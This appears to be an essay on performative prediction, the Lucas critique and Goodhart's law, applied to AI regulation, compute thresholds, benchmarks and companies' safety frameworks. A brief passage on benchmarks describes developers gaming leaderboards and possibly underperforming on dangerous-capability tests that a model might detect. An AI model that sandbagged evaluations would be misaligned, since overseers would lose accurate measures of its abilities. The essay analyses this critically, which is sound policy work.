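The agency could still be right on average by choosing its forecast at random each year. If it says "just under 0.5" four-sevenths of the time and 0.5 the rest of the time, the average chance of an incident is (4/7 × 0.8) + (3/7 × 0.1) = 0.5, which matches the average forecast. But this is a poor sort of accuracy, because incidents would occur in 80 per cent of the years with the lower forecast and 10 per cent of the years with the higher one. Choosing at random is also dangerous, since there would be an incident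 in half of all years. Most people would surely prefer that the agency always say 0.5, which would be wrong by 40 percentage points every year but would lead to an incident in only one year out of ten.

It is better to publish two conditional predictions: the chance is 80 per cent if the companies carry on and 10 per cent if they stop. Both are accurate whatever the companies do. The law could then refer to the risk if the companies carry on, which does not change when a halt begins.

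Finally, suppose that alarm makes matters worse, as in Merton's bank. The chance of an incident is 0.1 if p is below 0.5 and 0.9 otherwise, perhaps because a frightening forecast convinces each company that its rivals have given up on safety. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 would then both be accurate. An agency that published 0.9 every year would build up an excellent record, but nobody could tell from that record that a forecast below 0.5 would have prevented most of the incidents. Since both forecasts are accurate, somebody has to choose between them on other grounds. Nearly everyone would choose 0.1, but the agency would have to be confident that it understood how the public would react, because the forecast would be false if it had misjudged them.

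### Predictions that change their own data

Computer scientists took up the problem again when companies began using machine learning to make predictions about millions of people. Performative prediction, the mathematical study of predictions that alter the outcomes they predict, began with a 2020 paper by Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's examples include a video site that gives a prominent place to films it expects a viewer to like, which brings those films more clicks. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, however, drivers crowd onto it and make the prediction wrong.

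*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives more serious examples from medicine. A hospital may use a model to predict which patients will soon be readmitted, and give those patients extra care. If the care works, the prediction looks wrong. Another model may predict that a patient will die, and doctors may respond by withdrawing life-saving treatment, so the patient dies as a result. A naive accuracy check would score the model that led to the death above the one that helped patients.

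The theory's main device is the distribution map, a function that takes each possible predictor to the data the world will produce once people use it. The formula y = 0.6 − 0.5p is a very small distribution map. In ordinary machine learning the map is constant, because the data are the same whichever model the engineers choose. When it isn't constant, "the best predictor" can mean two things:

- A predictor is *stable* if no rival would have done better on the data that this predictor produced.
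- A predictor is *optimal* if no rival would do better on the data that the rival itself would produce.

An engineer can test for stability by collecting data after a model's release and checking whether any other model fits that data better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable predictors to echo chambers, because the evidence a stable predictor generates never counts against it. Testing for optimality is harder, because nobody has seen the data that would have resulted from releasing the other models.

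The careful public from the first invented case shows the difference. A forecast of 0.4 is stable, but if we score forecasts by their average squared error, as statisticians often do, 0.425 does slightly better (0.23875 against 0.24). The higher forecast makes people a little more careful, so incidents become a little rarer and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering. The forecaster gets a better score by pushing the world towards a state that is easier to forecast, rather than by learning to fit the world as it is. How far forecasters can steer depends on their power. For example, the head of a large AI company who predicts that a technology will arrive soon can also order people to build it.

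Engineers who notice that a model is out of date usually retrain it on the latest data. The 2020 paper proved that repeated retraining converges on a stable predictor under certain conditions, including that the data must not react too strongly to changes in the model. The agency's revisions could settle at 0.4 because the reaction to them was mild in this way. Retraining does not, in general, lead to the optimal predictor.

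### What a calibrated forecast can leave out

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 30 per cent chance happen 30 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proved that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, however people react to them. The 1954 papers had shown only that accurate forecasts exist, and only for continuous reactions. Perdomo's result also covers sudden jumps in how people react, like the one in the threshold law. Such jumps are common. School counsellors, for example, often give extra help to students whose predicted scores fall below a fixed line.

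The proof uses a demanding version of calibration. Let x stand for what the forecaster knows about a case. A test is a function c(x, p) that picks out some group of cases and forecasts, such as patients over sixty with a forecast near 0.3. The forecaster passes if the average of c(x, p) × (y − p) is close to zero for every test in a chosen set, so that the forecasts are neither too high nor too low for any of the groups. One of the procedures that Perdomo uses works like this:

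1. Look back at past errors, giving more weight to cases and forecasts that resemble the present one.
2. Choose the forecast at which the weighted errors cancel out. If none exists, forecast 0 or 1, depending on which way the errors lean.
3. Publish the forecast, observe the outcome and add the new error to the record.
4. After many rounds, handle each new case by picking one of the past forecasting rules at random and applying it.

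The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. The forecaster does not need to know why people react as they do.

Perdomo then showed how little use this can be. In his example, an event's chance is always 0.01 higher than the forecast if the forecast is 0.5 or less, and 0.01 lower if the forecast is above 0.5. A forecaster who switches at random between 0.5 and a figure just above it passes every test in a very large set, provided that the tests treat almost identical forecasts similarly. But since the forecast is always about 0.5, it explains none of the variance, so it doesn't help distinguish the occasions when the event happens from those when it doesn't. No other forecast would have a larger squared error. A forecaster who always announced 0 would be right 99 per cent of the time, and so would one who always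 announced 1. But the event would happen 1 per cent of the time under the first forecast and 99 per cent of the time under the second, so if it were a deadly disaster, far more people would die under the second.

For AI policy, the theorem's assumptions matter more than its conclusion. Outcomes must lie within fixed bounds, which is true of a yes-or-no question but not of the number of years until something happens. The forecaster must also be able to publish, see what happens and try again many times while the way people react stays the same. A hospital that discharges hundreds of patients a week comes fairly close to this.

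The arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, does not come close to meeting the conditions of Perdomo's theorem. It will happen once or not at all, so there are no past errors to cancel out. Asking whether it will happen by 2030 puts bounds on the outcome but does not make it repeat. Choosing a forecast at random makes sense over a thousand cases, but with a single case it just means publishing a random number. The public also changes, because people who have read one alarming forecast react differently to the next. A calibrated record on hundreds of smaller questions about AI would be a reason to take a forecaster seriously, but the theorem would still guarantee nothing about the one large question.

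### Is the problem peculiar to the social sciences?

Merton thought that self-fulfilling prophecies were "peculiar to human affairs", since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. Harel, a philosopher at Oxford, disagrees, but he first asks when people's reactions to a forecast make prediction impossible. He sorts these reactions by whether anyone can foresee them and whether people are trying to prove the forecast wrong.

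Harel argues that even when reactions are foreseeable and well-meant, like those of Buck's wheat farmers, an accurate forecast may not exist, because real reactions are often not continuous. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share of the vote can only be a multiple of 10 per cent. Shoppers respond differently to $39.99 and $40. The voting example proves little, since in a city of a million voters the gaps between possible results are too small to matter. The price example is better, and official thresholds, like the one in the invented law, are probably a bigger problem than either.

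Other reactions are creative. Harel imagines a physicist who correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth in a hundred days and that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer who reads the forecast invents one that can. Popper's point about the growth of knowledge applies here. As Harel admits, people also invent things without a forecast, but a frightening one gives them a strong reason to try.

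People may also set out to make the forecast fail. Grunberg and Modigliani compared this to a game of matching coins in which the forecaster has to show a coin first, and they thought it rarely mattered in practice. Harel suspects it matters more. If a ministry sets the price of wheat using its own forecast of supply, farmers who want a higher price can grow less than the ministry expects and then blame the ministry for the shortage. Harel offers this only as a possible explanation of the shortages that often follow price controls, and firms that do it have good reason to hide it. An AI company that dislikes a regulator's forecasts could have a similar motive. The errors of Perdomo's procedure cancel out over many rounds even against such opponents, but any single forecast can still fail.

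This also happens outside the social sciences. The asteroid forecast comes from physics, and Harel's real example is the snow leopard. Several decades ago, many zoologists expected it to become extinct soon. Governments and charities responded with conservation programmes, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature stopped listing it as endangered, though better counting may account for part of that change. These cases need somebody who believes the forecast and can affect the outcome, whichever science produced it.

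Harel also asks whether only humans can react to a forecast. In 1956 the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum described a computer that predicts a missile will miss its target and sends the missile new instructions so that it hits. Buck replied that the missile only follows orders and has no beliefs to act on. Harel concludes that humans are the only agents we know of that react to forecasts in the required sense, but that animals, aliens or advanced AI could in principle do so too. This conclusion is too cautious for practical purposes. If a trading program reads a price forecast and sells, the price falls whether or not the program has beliefs. Language models also learn from text that includes forecasts about AI.

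### What the evidence from technology shows

It is much harder to show that a prediction about technology brought about its own success than to tell a story in which it did. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) requires that a different belief would have produced a different outcome, and that at least some of the people involved wrongly think their belief merely reflected the facts. Experiments give the best evidence for the first condition. In a 1968 study, researchers told teachers that certain pupils, in fact chosen at random, had unusual potential, and compared those pupils with their classmates at the end of the year. In another experiment, which bears more directly on how products spread, listeners were more likely to download a song if they believed it was popular.

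Without an experiment, it is hard to separate the effect of an idea from the character of the people who take it up. *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science* (Lowe, 2018) discusses a well-known example from experiments in 1981, in which most groups gave 40 to 60 per cent of their money to a common fund, but graduate students of economics gave only about 20 per cent. Economic theory often assumes that people are selfish, and studying it may have made the students more selfish, or selfish people may be more likely to study economics. Researchers have found some evidence for each explanation.

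Moore's law began in 1965, when Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. He later changed the doubling period to two years. From the 1990s the chip industry published joint roadmaps with target dates for each new generation of chips. Moore came to describe his law as more or less self-fulfilling, because companies expected to lose to their competitors if they fell behind it.

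The roadmaps show that companies used the trend to plan, so here there is evidence that a forecast affected conduct. We can only guess how much slower progress would have been without it. The doubling began before anybody had predicted it, which suggests that the technology allowed it anyway, and the shared expectation did not prevent a slowdown when components became difficult and expensive to shrink. Moore's law also fails Biggs's second condition, because the chipmakers understood that their belief in the trend helped to sustain it. It resembles driving on the left in Britain, Biggs's example of a convention that people follow because they expect others to.

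**Talk of an AI race.** Merton mentioned two nations that each believe war is inevitable, arm in response to each other and so bring the war closer. AI companies could plausibly do something similar if each releases systems early because it expects the others to. A 2015 email that later came out in a lawsuit is direct evidence that such beliefs have influenced decisions. In it, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that it was probably impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. The two helped to found OpenAI later that year. The email records a motive, but it doesn't show whether Altman would have started a laboratory anyway, or whether AI would have advanced more slowly if he hadn't.

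The evidence on governments is weaker. *The Stories We Govern By*, by Oldenburg and Papyshev, compares a text by a group that fears human extinction, a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen in favour of faster progress, and a statement by critics of AI's present harms. It argues that all three narratives narrow the policies governments will consider and make AI's path seem fixed. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the paper has no data on what officials did after reading the texts. Officials may also talk about a race to justify spending they wanted for other reasons.

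A false belief about a rival's strength can seem to explain an arms buildup without being its main cause. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had only a few, but the United States still went on to build about a thousand Minuteman missiles. If the false belief had been the main cause, correcting it should have made more difference.

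**Scenario forecasts.** *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025, tells a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research while an American company races a Chinese one. It has two endings, one in which the race continues and leads to human extinction, and one in which the Americans slow down. Vice President JD Vance said the following month that he had read it, but whether it changed what anyone did is conjecture. It could have frightened some readers into supporting a slowdown and persuaded others that their side had to win. Pointing to readers who went on to work on AI safety would not settle this question, because people who were already worried were more likely to read it. The scenario's accuracy will not show whether it influenced anyone either. An experiment could answer part of the question by giving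 the scenario to a random half of a group of officials and asking all of them to choose between the same policies.

**Computer science enrolment.** Fewer students enrolled in computer science at American universities in 2026, after many public predictions that AI would replace programmers.

The timing alone does not show that the predictions caused the fall. Entry-level programming jobs had already become scarcer, so students may have been reacting to their older friends' trouble finding work rather than to forecasts. Changes in the number of foreign students could also explain some of the fall. To separate these causes, researchers could show different job forecasts to randomly chosen school-leavers and record what they apply to study. They could also compare students who read the same forecasts but live in places with different job markets for programmers.

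Even if the predictions did cause the fall, it isn't clear whether that will make them come true. Fewer students now will mean fewer new programmers in about four years. If companies still want them, graduates will find work more easily than the forecasts implied, just as the price of wheat rose for Buck's farmers. But if companies respond to the shortage by giving more of the work to AI, the jobs will disappear as predicted.

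## Does a regularity survive when a rule is built on it?

People have a stronger reason to react to a rule than to a forecast, because breaking a rule may bring a fine. So when a government bases a rule on a dependable pattern, people may change their behavior in ways that end the pattern. The best-known case comes from economics, where policymakers once thought they could lower unemployment by accepting a little more inflation.

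### The Phillips curve

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips compared British wage growth with unemployment over nearly a century. Wages rose faster when unemployment was lower, and the curve he fitted to data from 1861 to 1913 also matched later decades well. Two years later Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a similar curve for the United States, with price inflation in place of wage growth, and called it a "menu of choice". They estimated that stable prices would require 5 to 6 per cent unemployment.

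According to Bryan, in *The Great Inflation*, American policymakers in the 1960s and 1970s relied on the Phillips curve and assumed that modestly higher inflation could permanently lower unemployment. Economists often blame Samuelson and Solow for this, which is a little unfair. Schwarzer, in *Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips Curve and the "Menu of Choice"*, shows that they doubted whether the curve would remain stable, since years of rising prices might change expectations in ways that caused more inflation. Forder (2010), in *Economists on Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips curve*, rejects the common view that they presented the curve as a stable relation for governments to exploit.

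Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman warned in 1967 and 1968 that this trade-off would not last. To illustrate their reasoning with invented numbers, suppose that u = 5 − 0.5(π − πᵉ), where u is the unemployment rate, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expect, all in per cent.

1. Prices have risen by 1 per cent a year for a long time, so everybody expects 1 per cent. Unemployment is 5 per cent.
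2. The government pushes inflation up to 3 per cent. Employers' products sell for more than they expected, while wages agreed earlier have not caught up, so they hire. Unemployment falls to 4 per cent, as the old data would suggest.
3. Workers and suppliers notice, and write 3 per cent into their next contracts. The extra hiring no longer pays. Unemployment returns to 5 per cent, but inflation stays at 3.
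4. To get unemployment back to 4 per cent, the government now needs inflation of 5 per cent, and after that 7.

In 1964 American inflation was about 1 per cent and unemployment was 5 per cent. Ten years later, as Bryan reports, inflation was over 12 per cent and unemployment was above 7. By the summer of 1980 inflation was close to 14.5 per cent, and unemployment was higher than in 1974.

### The Lucas critique

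The American economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), made this into a general argument against using statistical models of the economy to choose between policies:

1. The equations in such a model summarise the decisions of people and firms.
2. People and firms choose what suits them best under the conditions they expect.
3. Government policy is one of those conditions.
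4. So a change of policy changes the decisions, and equations estimated under the old policy no longer describe them.

This is the Lucas critique. In Lucas's own model, the slope of the Phillips curve can change as well as its position. A seller sees the price of her own goods but not the general price level. When her price rises, she should produce more if demand for her goods has grown, but not if all prices have risen. She has to judge from experience which has happened, so her response is proportional to θ = τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ² measures how much prices vary across markets and σ² measures how much the general price level departs from what people expected.

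If τ² is 4 and σ² is 1, then θ is 0.8. If the government tries to exploit the curve and makes inflation erratic, σ² might rise to 16, which would reduce θ to 0.2. The same price surprise would then have a quarter of its old effect on output.

None of this seriously undermines ordinary short-term forecasting. Lucas praised the forecasters of his day, who stayed accurate partly by adjusting their equations whenever recent errors leaned in one direction. He objected that people treated this accuracy as evidence that the models could also predict what would happen under new policies.

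A policy's effect can depend heavily on how long people expect it to last. Lucas considered a tax credit for companies that invest in equipment. A study he discussed had assumed that companies would treat the credit as permanent, but if they expect it to come and go, they have a good reason to buy while it lasts. In one of his calculations, where the credit is typically off for five years and on for one, switching it on has about 4.5 times the effect that the study's assumption implies. A subsidy for AI safety testing could likewise produce a burst of testing before it expires and little afterwards.

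Economists still dispute how much of the 1970s the Lucas critique explains. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) collects replies from economists who built the models Lucas criticized. Alan Blinder argued that oil prices, which quadrupled after October 1973, did most of the damage, and that a Phillips curve with oil prices added still fitted the data. He found no sign that people had changed how they responded to past inflation. Stanley Fischer accepted the critique's logic but complained that Lucas's supporters had asserted its practical importance without demonstrating it. His complaint seems fair, since the critique gives a reason to check whether a pattern will survive a new policy but doesn't establish whether it will.

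Lucas thought some policy predictions were possible. If a government changes policy through a series of unexplained decisions, nobody can predict how people will respond, because nobody knows what they will think the policy is. If it announces a clear rule and keeps to it, economists can try to estimate the response. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will react must take them "into their confidence".

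### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Charles Goodhart met a similar problem as an adviser at the Bank of England. Economists at the Bank had found a stable relation between the amount of money people held and things such as incomes and interest rates, and judged it accurate enough to guide policy. In 1971 the authorities adopted a new approach to managing money. Goodhart (1984) wrote in *Problems of Monetary Management* that the results were "troublesome and at times unhappy", and Hacche had to re-examine the equations in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*. Goodhart's law, in its original wording, is that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it the form most people know, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure.

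*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) illustrates the law with wedding rings. Ring sales in April predict weddings in June and, less reliably, births a year or so later. But a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would fail, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying.

Steele considers Goodhart's law more pessimistic than the Lucas critique, since Lucas allows for models that survive a change of policy by including people's reactions to it. Goodhart's law also covers cases where nobody reacts. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways that relying on a metric can go wrong, one of which is chance. An agency that gives a prize to the laboratory with the best safety score will tend to pick one that was lucky as well as good, even if no laboratory has tried to influence its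 score.

Not every broken regularity is an example of the law. The Bank of England's *Financial change and broad money* reports that the link between money and incomes in Britain became increasingly unpredictable after 1980. It points to changes in how banks and other lenders did business. Some of those changes would probably have happened whatever the Bank was targeting, so their effect on the link is drift.

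In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed what is now called Campbell's law: the more officials use a social statistic to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the work it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples is the share of crimes that a police force solves. Under pressure to raise it, some police did not record complaints until they had solved them. Others corrupted justice as well as the statistic by offering burglars lighter sentences for confessing to additional burglaries, some of which the burglars had probably not committed.

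The Lucas critique requires only that people pursue their own interests under a new policy. Workers who demanded higher wages in the 1970s undermined the Phillips curve without meaning to, and most had presumably never heard of it. Because Campbell's law concerns people who know they are being judged by a number, it is more useful to anyone who collects safety data from companies.

### A fine that improves the figures

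Suppose AI laboratories have 50 safety incidents a year and report 80 per cent of them, so the regulator receives 40 reports. To make the laboratories more careful, the regulator starts fining them for every incident they report.

Staff stop writing down failures that nobody outside would notice, so other teams repeat the same mistakes. Incidents rise to 60, but the reporting rate falls to 40 per cent, so the regulator receives 24 reports. Because reports have fallen by 40 per cent, it declares the fine a success, although harm has risen by 20 per cent.

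A regulator that corrected for underreporting would do no better if it used the old reporting rate. It would divide 24 by 0.8 and estimate 30 incidents, half the true number. It could not detect the error from the reports alone, because 30 incidents at the old rate and 60 at the new one both produce 24 reports.

The regulator needs a count that does not depend on what the laboratories choose to report. If its inspectors searched a random sample of system logs and found 20 incidents, of which the laboratories had reported 8, the estimated reporting rate would be 40 per cent. Dividing the 24 reported incidents by 0.4 would then give an estimated total of 60. The estimate would be rough with so few cases, and it would fail if laboratories also deleted their logs.

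Removing the reason for hiding incidents would be better still. Michelson (2023), in *Reflexive Measurement*, distinguishes measurements that change only the data, as when people lie in a survey, from measurements that change the thing being measured. Where only the data change, Michelson proposes designing the measurement so that people benefit from telling the truth. Here the regulator could do that by fining concealment. Suppose a laboratory is fined F for an incident it reports and C for one it is caught hiding, and the probability of being caught is q. A laboratory that cares only about money will report when F is less than q × C. If one hidden incident in four is discovered, the fine for hiding must be more than four times the fine for reporting. If reporting carries no fine, any fine for hiding is enough in theory, but in practice reporting also brings bad publicity and takes up staff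 time.

### When a model makes itself truer

Sometimes using a model makes the world fit it better. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found the best-known example in the market for share options. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price by a certain date. In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton worked out what an option should cost, given the share's current price, the fixed price, the time left, the interest rate and how much the share price fluctuates. An options exchange opened in Chicago the same year, and at first its prices differed a good deal from those the formula gave.

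MacKenzie and Yuval Millo described how the gap closed. Traders bought printed sheets of the formula's prices and carried them onto the trading floor. When an option cost more than the sheet's price, they sold it and bought shares to protect themselves, and their selling pushed the price down towards the formula's. By the later 1970s, market prices fit the formula well. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) sets out MacKenzie's distinctions between a model that people merely use, one whose use has some effect, and one whose use makes the world more like the model. MacKenzie called the last of these "Barnesian" performativity, after the sociologist Barry Barnes.

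Trading also became cheaper and borrowing easier in those years, which brought the market closer to the formula's assumptions, so prices might have moved towards the formula even without the sheets. The fit broke down after the stock market crash of October 1987, when options that protect against a large fall became much more expensive than the formula implies, and they have stayed that way. MacKenzie thought that a hedging technique derived from the same theory may have made the crash worse. If so, using the theory made it more accurate at first and less accurate later.

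This case differs from the fine in what people gained by responding. A trader made money by moving prices towards the formula, while a laboratory saves money by misreporting. Before adopting a measure, a regulator can ask which kind of response it would reward.

### Which relations can guide policy

A regularity can guide policy if it still holds when somebody intervenes. Long before Lucas, the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch called such relations "autonomous". The physical link between the number of chips in a data centre and the electricity it uses is highly autonomous, while the link between reports and incidents is much less so, as the invented fine shows.

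A regulator rarely needs to find every autonomous relation in an industry, which would be a hopeless task. Jacob Marschak, whose work Lucas acknowledged as a forerunner of his own, explained why in 1953 with the example of a company deciding how much to produce. If taxes will stay the same, the company needs to know only how its profits have varied with its output. If taxes will move within a range it has already experienced, it needs to know how profits varied with output and tax together. It needs a full account of its costs and its customers' demand only when it faces a kind of tax it has never paid. The economist James Heckman later gave the name "Marschak's maxim" to the general lesson that a particular policy question often requires only part of a full model.

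An AI regulator that wants to raise an existing fine for concealment from $1 million to $1.5 million may therefore need only a record of how reporting changed when fines varied between $500,000 and $2 million. If it wants to replace fines with licences, it will also have to find out why companies report at all.

Several kinds of data would help to identify these relations for AI companies:

- **Independent counts of incidents,** starting before a rule takes effect, so that a change in reporting does not look like a change in safety.
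- **Variation in the rule.** There are too few leading developers to divide into two groups, but a regulator could choose at random which products, data centres or months to inspect closely.
- **Dated records of what companies expected.** Lawrence Klein, one of the economists Lucas criticised, wanted to ask people directly what they anticipated instead of deducing it from a theory, and there are few enough AI companies to make this practical.

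Economists often compare companies just above a legal threshold with companies just below it. That would be risky here, because the method works when companies cannot choose which side they are on, and a developer can often choose how large a model to train. An unusual cluster of models just under the threshold would still show that the threshold was affecting decisions.

### Compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2025, the developer of such a model has had to evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. A California law in force since January 2026 sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with revenues above $500 million. Both laws treat computing power as a sign of capability because models trained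 with more of it have generally been able to do more.

Developers could weaken that relation in several ways. They could stop training just short of the threshold, train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or have a model do more of its computing when it answers a question, which doesn't count as training. They could also build on another company's model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

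All of these responses are predictions, and so far no major developer has admitted to using any of them to avoid the law. The available data could easily be misread as evidence of avoidance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less computing power than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributed the drop to OpenAI finding better returns from a later stage of training. GPT-5 came out within a week of the start of the European duties, but it was probably well above the European line anyway. The episode looks like drift, although it weakens the threshold as much as deliberate avoidance would.

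The best-documented response to a technical threshold in AI is Nvidia's response to US export controls on chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with a connection slow enough to fall under the limit. The government rewrote the rule a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to comply. In April 2025 the government required a licence for that one too. Nvidia's response is clear because it designed and sold these chips openly, but training runs are much harder for outsiders to observe.

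### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes three ways a benchmark loses its meaning once developers aim for high scores on it: its questions leak into training data, developers report results selectively, or they tune their models to please the people who rate them. The score then increasingly reflects developers' efforts to raise it.

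There is good evidence that developers have done some of this. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking the public to vote between two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before releasing its Llama 4 models. Testing many variants and publishing only the best result inflates the score even if the variants are equally good. If their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 will be about 20 points too high on average. Meta also advertised a high ranking for a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, which differed from the version it released to the public.

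SWE-bench Verified is a more mixed case. It consists of 500 real programming problems that OpenAI helped select in 2024, after programmers had checked them. For more than a year it was the main public test of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its confidence in the benchmark because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

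Only the first of these could be an example of Goodhart's law, and even that is debatable, because the problems come from public code and could have entered the training data unintentionally. The faults in the tests were there from the beginning, and they mattered more as models improved because they caused a larger share of the remaining failures. A regulator that blamed everything on gaming would tighten security around the benchmark without fixing its faulty tests.

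Developers have so far wanted high scores because high scores sell products. A safety law could give them a reason to want low ones if it imposed costly duties on any model that scored above a certain level on a test of dangerous abilities. Developers might then try less hard to bring out everything a model can do, whether or not the model itself can detect the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors with access to non-public information check developers' claims, which would make any lack of effort harder to hide.

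### Companies' own safety frameworks

Many leading developers have published frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. Because the companies write these rules themselves, they can change inconvenient ones.

OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly changed their safety commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its stricter security standard to exclude theft by certain sophisticated insiders, about a week before it first applied the standard to a new model. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training more capable models if it could not ensure in advance that its safeguards were adequate. One of its reasons was that stopping alone would achieve little if competitors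 carried on.

The revisions are public, but their motives are harder to establish. A company that has just tried to meet a standard knows more about it than when it wrote it, and some revisions have made frameworks stricter. In September 2025, for example, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks. The timing of Anthropic's change in May 2025 is consistent both with a company loosening a rule as it begins to bind and with a company examining a requirement closely only when it has to meet it. Dated internal records showing what Anthropic knew about the new model when it proposed the change would help distinguish these explanations.

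California's law may produce some of this evidence, because it requires large developers to publish their frameworks, follow them, and explain any significant change within 30 days. It may also lead companies to make vaguer commitments, because they face a penalty for breaking the ones they make. Researchers could test this by counting the specific, checkable commitments in each company's framework before and after January 2026.

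## How well can the spread of a technology be predicted?

Patterns that depend on what companies choose to report can disappear once a regulator relies on them. The spread of new technologies looks more dependable. Among both farmers buying machinery and doctors prescribing new drugs, a few started early, most followed within a fairly short period, and the rest came later. A graph of users against time forms a stretched-out S. This S-curve is the best candidate for a law of society about technology, if there is one. A regulator who could rely on it would know roughly how long there was to prepare.

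### Hybrid corn and the S-curve

The best-known evidence is about seed. Breeders make hybrid corn by crossing different strains, and it yields about 15 to 20 per cent more than the older kinds, which American farmers began to abandon in the 1930s. The economist Zvi Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted one formula, the logistic curve, to the figures for each state and for smaller districts:

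y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

Here y(t) is the share of corn land planted with hybrids in year t, and K is the ceiling where the curve levels off. The curve's steepness depends on b, and a sets how early it climbs. Growth is fastest when y is half of K.

Many things follow an S-curve, so the fit was not very surprising. Griliches's main contribution was to explain why the curves differed from place to place, which he attributed mostly to profit. Parts of Iowa had a tenth of their corn land under hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that level only after 1948. Griliches's *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960) traces the delay to the supply of seed, not to backwardness among southern farmers. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region, seed companies went first to the biggest markets, and good southern hybrids appeared only in the mid-1940s.

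Once the seed was on sale, farmers switched faster where the land was better, because a 20 per cent gain adds more corn to a large harvest than to a small one. Hybrids went from 12 to 88 per cent of the land in four years where the adoption rate, b, was 1, and in eight years where it was 0.5. In the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, where hybrids were often unprofitable, they levelled off at 30 to 60 per cent.

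Griliches warned that the ceiling was "not unique or constant" and would move if breeders produced better hybrids. Nearly all American corn is hybrid today, so the western ceilings, which fitted the data well in 1959, were temporary.

In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the sociologist Everett Rogers called the first 2.5 per cent of adopters "innovators", the next 13.5 per cent "early adopters", the next 34 per cent the "early majority", and so on down to the "laggards". He got these percentages by dividing a bell curve at fixed points, though people often quote them as findings. They are shares of the people who will *eventually* adopt a technology, so anyone who says that AI has reached the early majority is assuming how many people will eventually adopt it.

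Rogers's list of what makes an innovation spread quickly is more useful. It helps if the innovation is clearly better than what it replaces, fits people's habits and is simple to use, and if people can try it cheaply and see how it worked for others. Iowa farmers cared about cheap trials, and almost none planted all their land with hybrid corn the first time. A free chatbot is very easy to try.

### The Bass model

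In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass wrote down an S-curve in which people adopt for two reasons, their own interest and the example of others:

f(t) = (p + qF(t)) × (1 − F(t))

- F(t) is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t.
- f(t) is the rate at which new people are adopting, as a share of eventual adopters per year.
- p, the coefficient of innovation, is the yearly rate at which people who haven't adopted would do so without any influence from existing users.
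- q, the coefficient of imitation, measures how much that rate rises as other people adopt.
- m, the number of eventual adopters, turns shares into people: m × F(t) have adopted by time t.

A 1990 review of some two hundred applications found average values of about p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. With these, the adoption rate among people who have not yet adopted is 3 per cent a year at launch and 22 per cent a year once half of the eventual adopters have joined. The number of new adopters peaks at

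t* = ln(q/p) / (p + q) = ln(0.38/0.03) / 0.41 ≈ 6.2 years,

when about 46 per cent have adopted. After that, there are too few people left for the rising rate to make up for it.

The date of the peak depends heavily on p, which is hard to estimate early on because few people have adopted the technology. If p were 0.003 instead of 0.03, and q stayed the same, the peak would come after 12.6 years. Vijay Mahajan, Eitan Muller and Bass himself conceded in a 1990 review that by the time there are enough data to estimate the model reliably, it is too late to use it for forecasting. Forecasters usually borrow p and q from similar products instead, which only works if they choose the right products.

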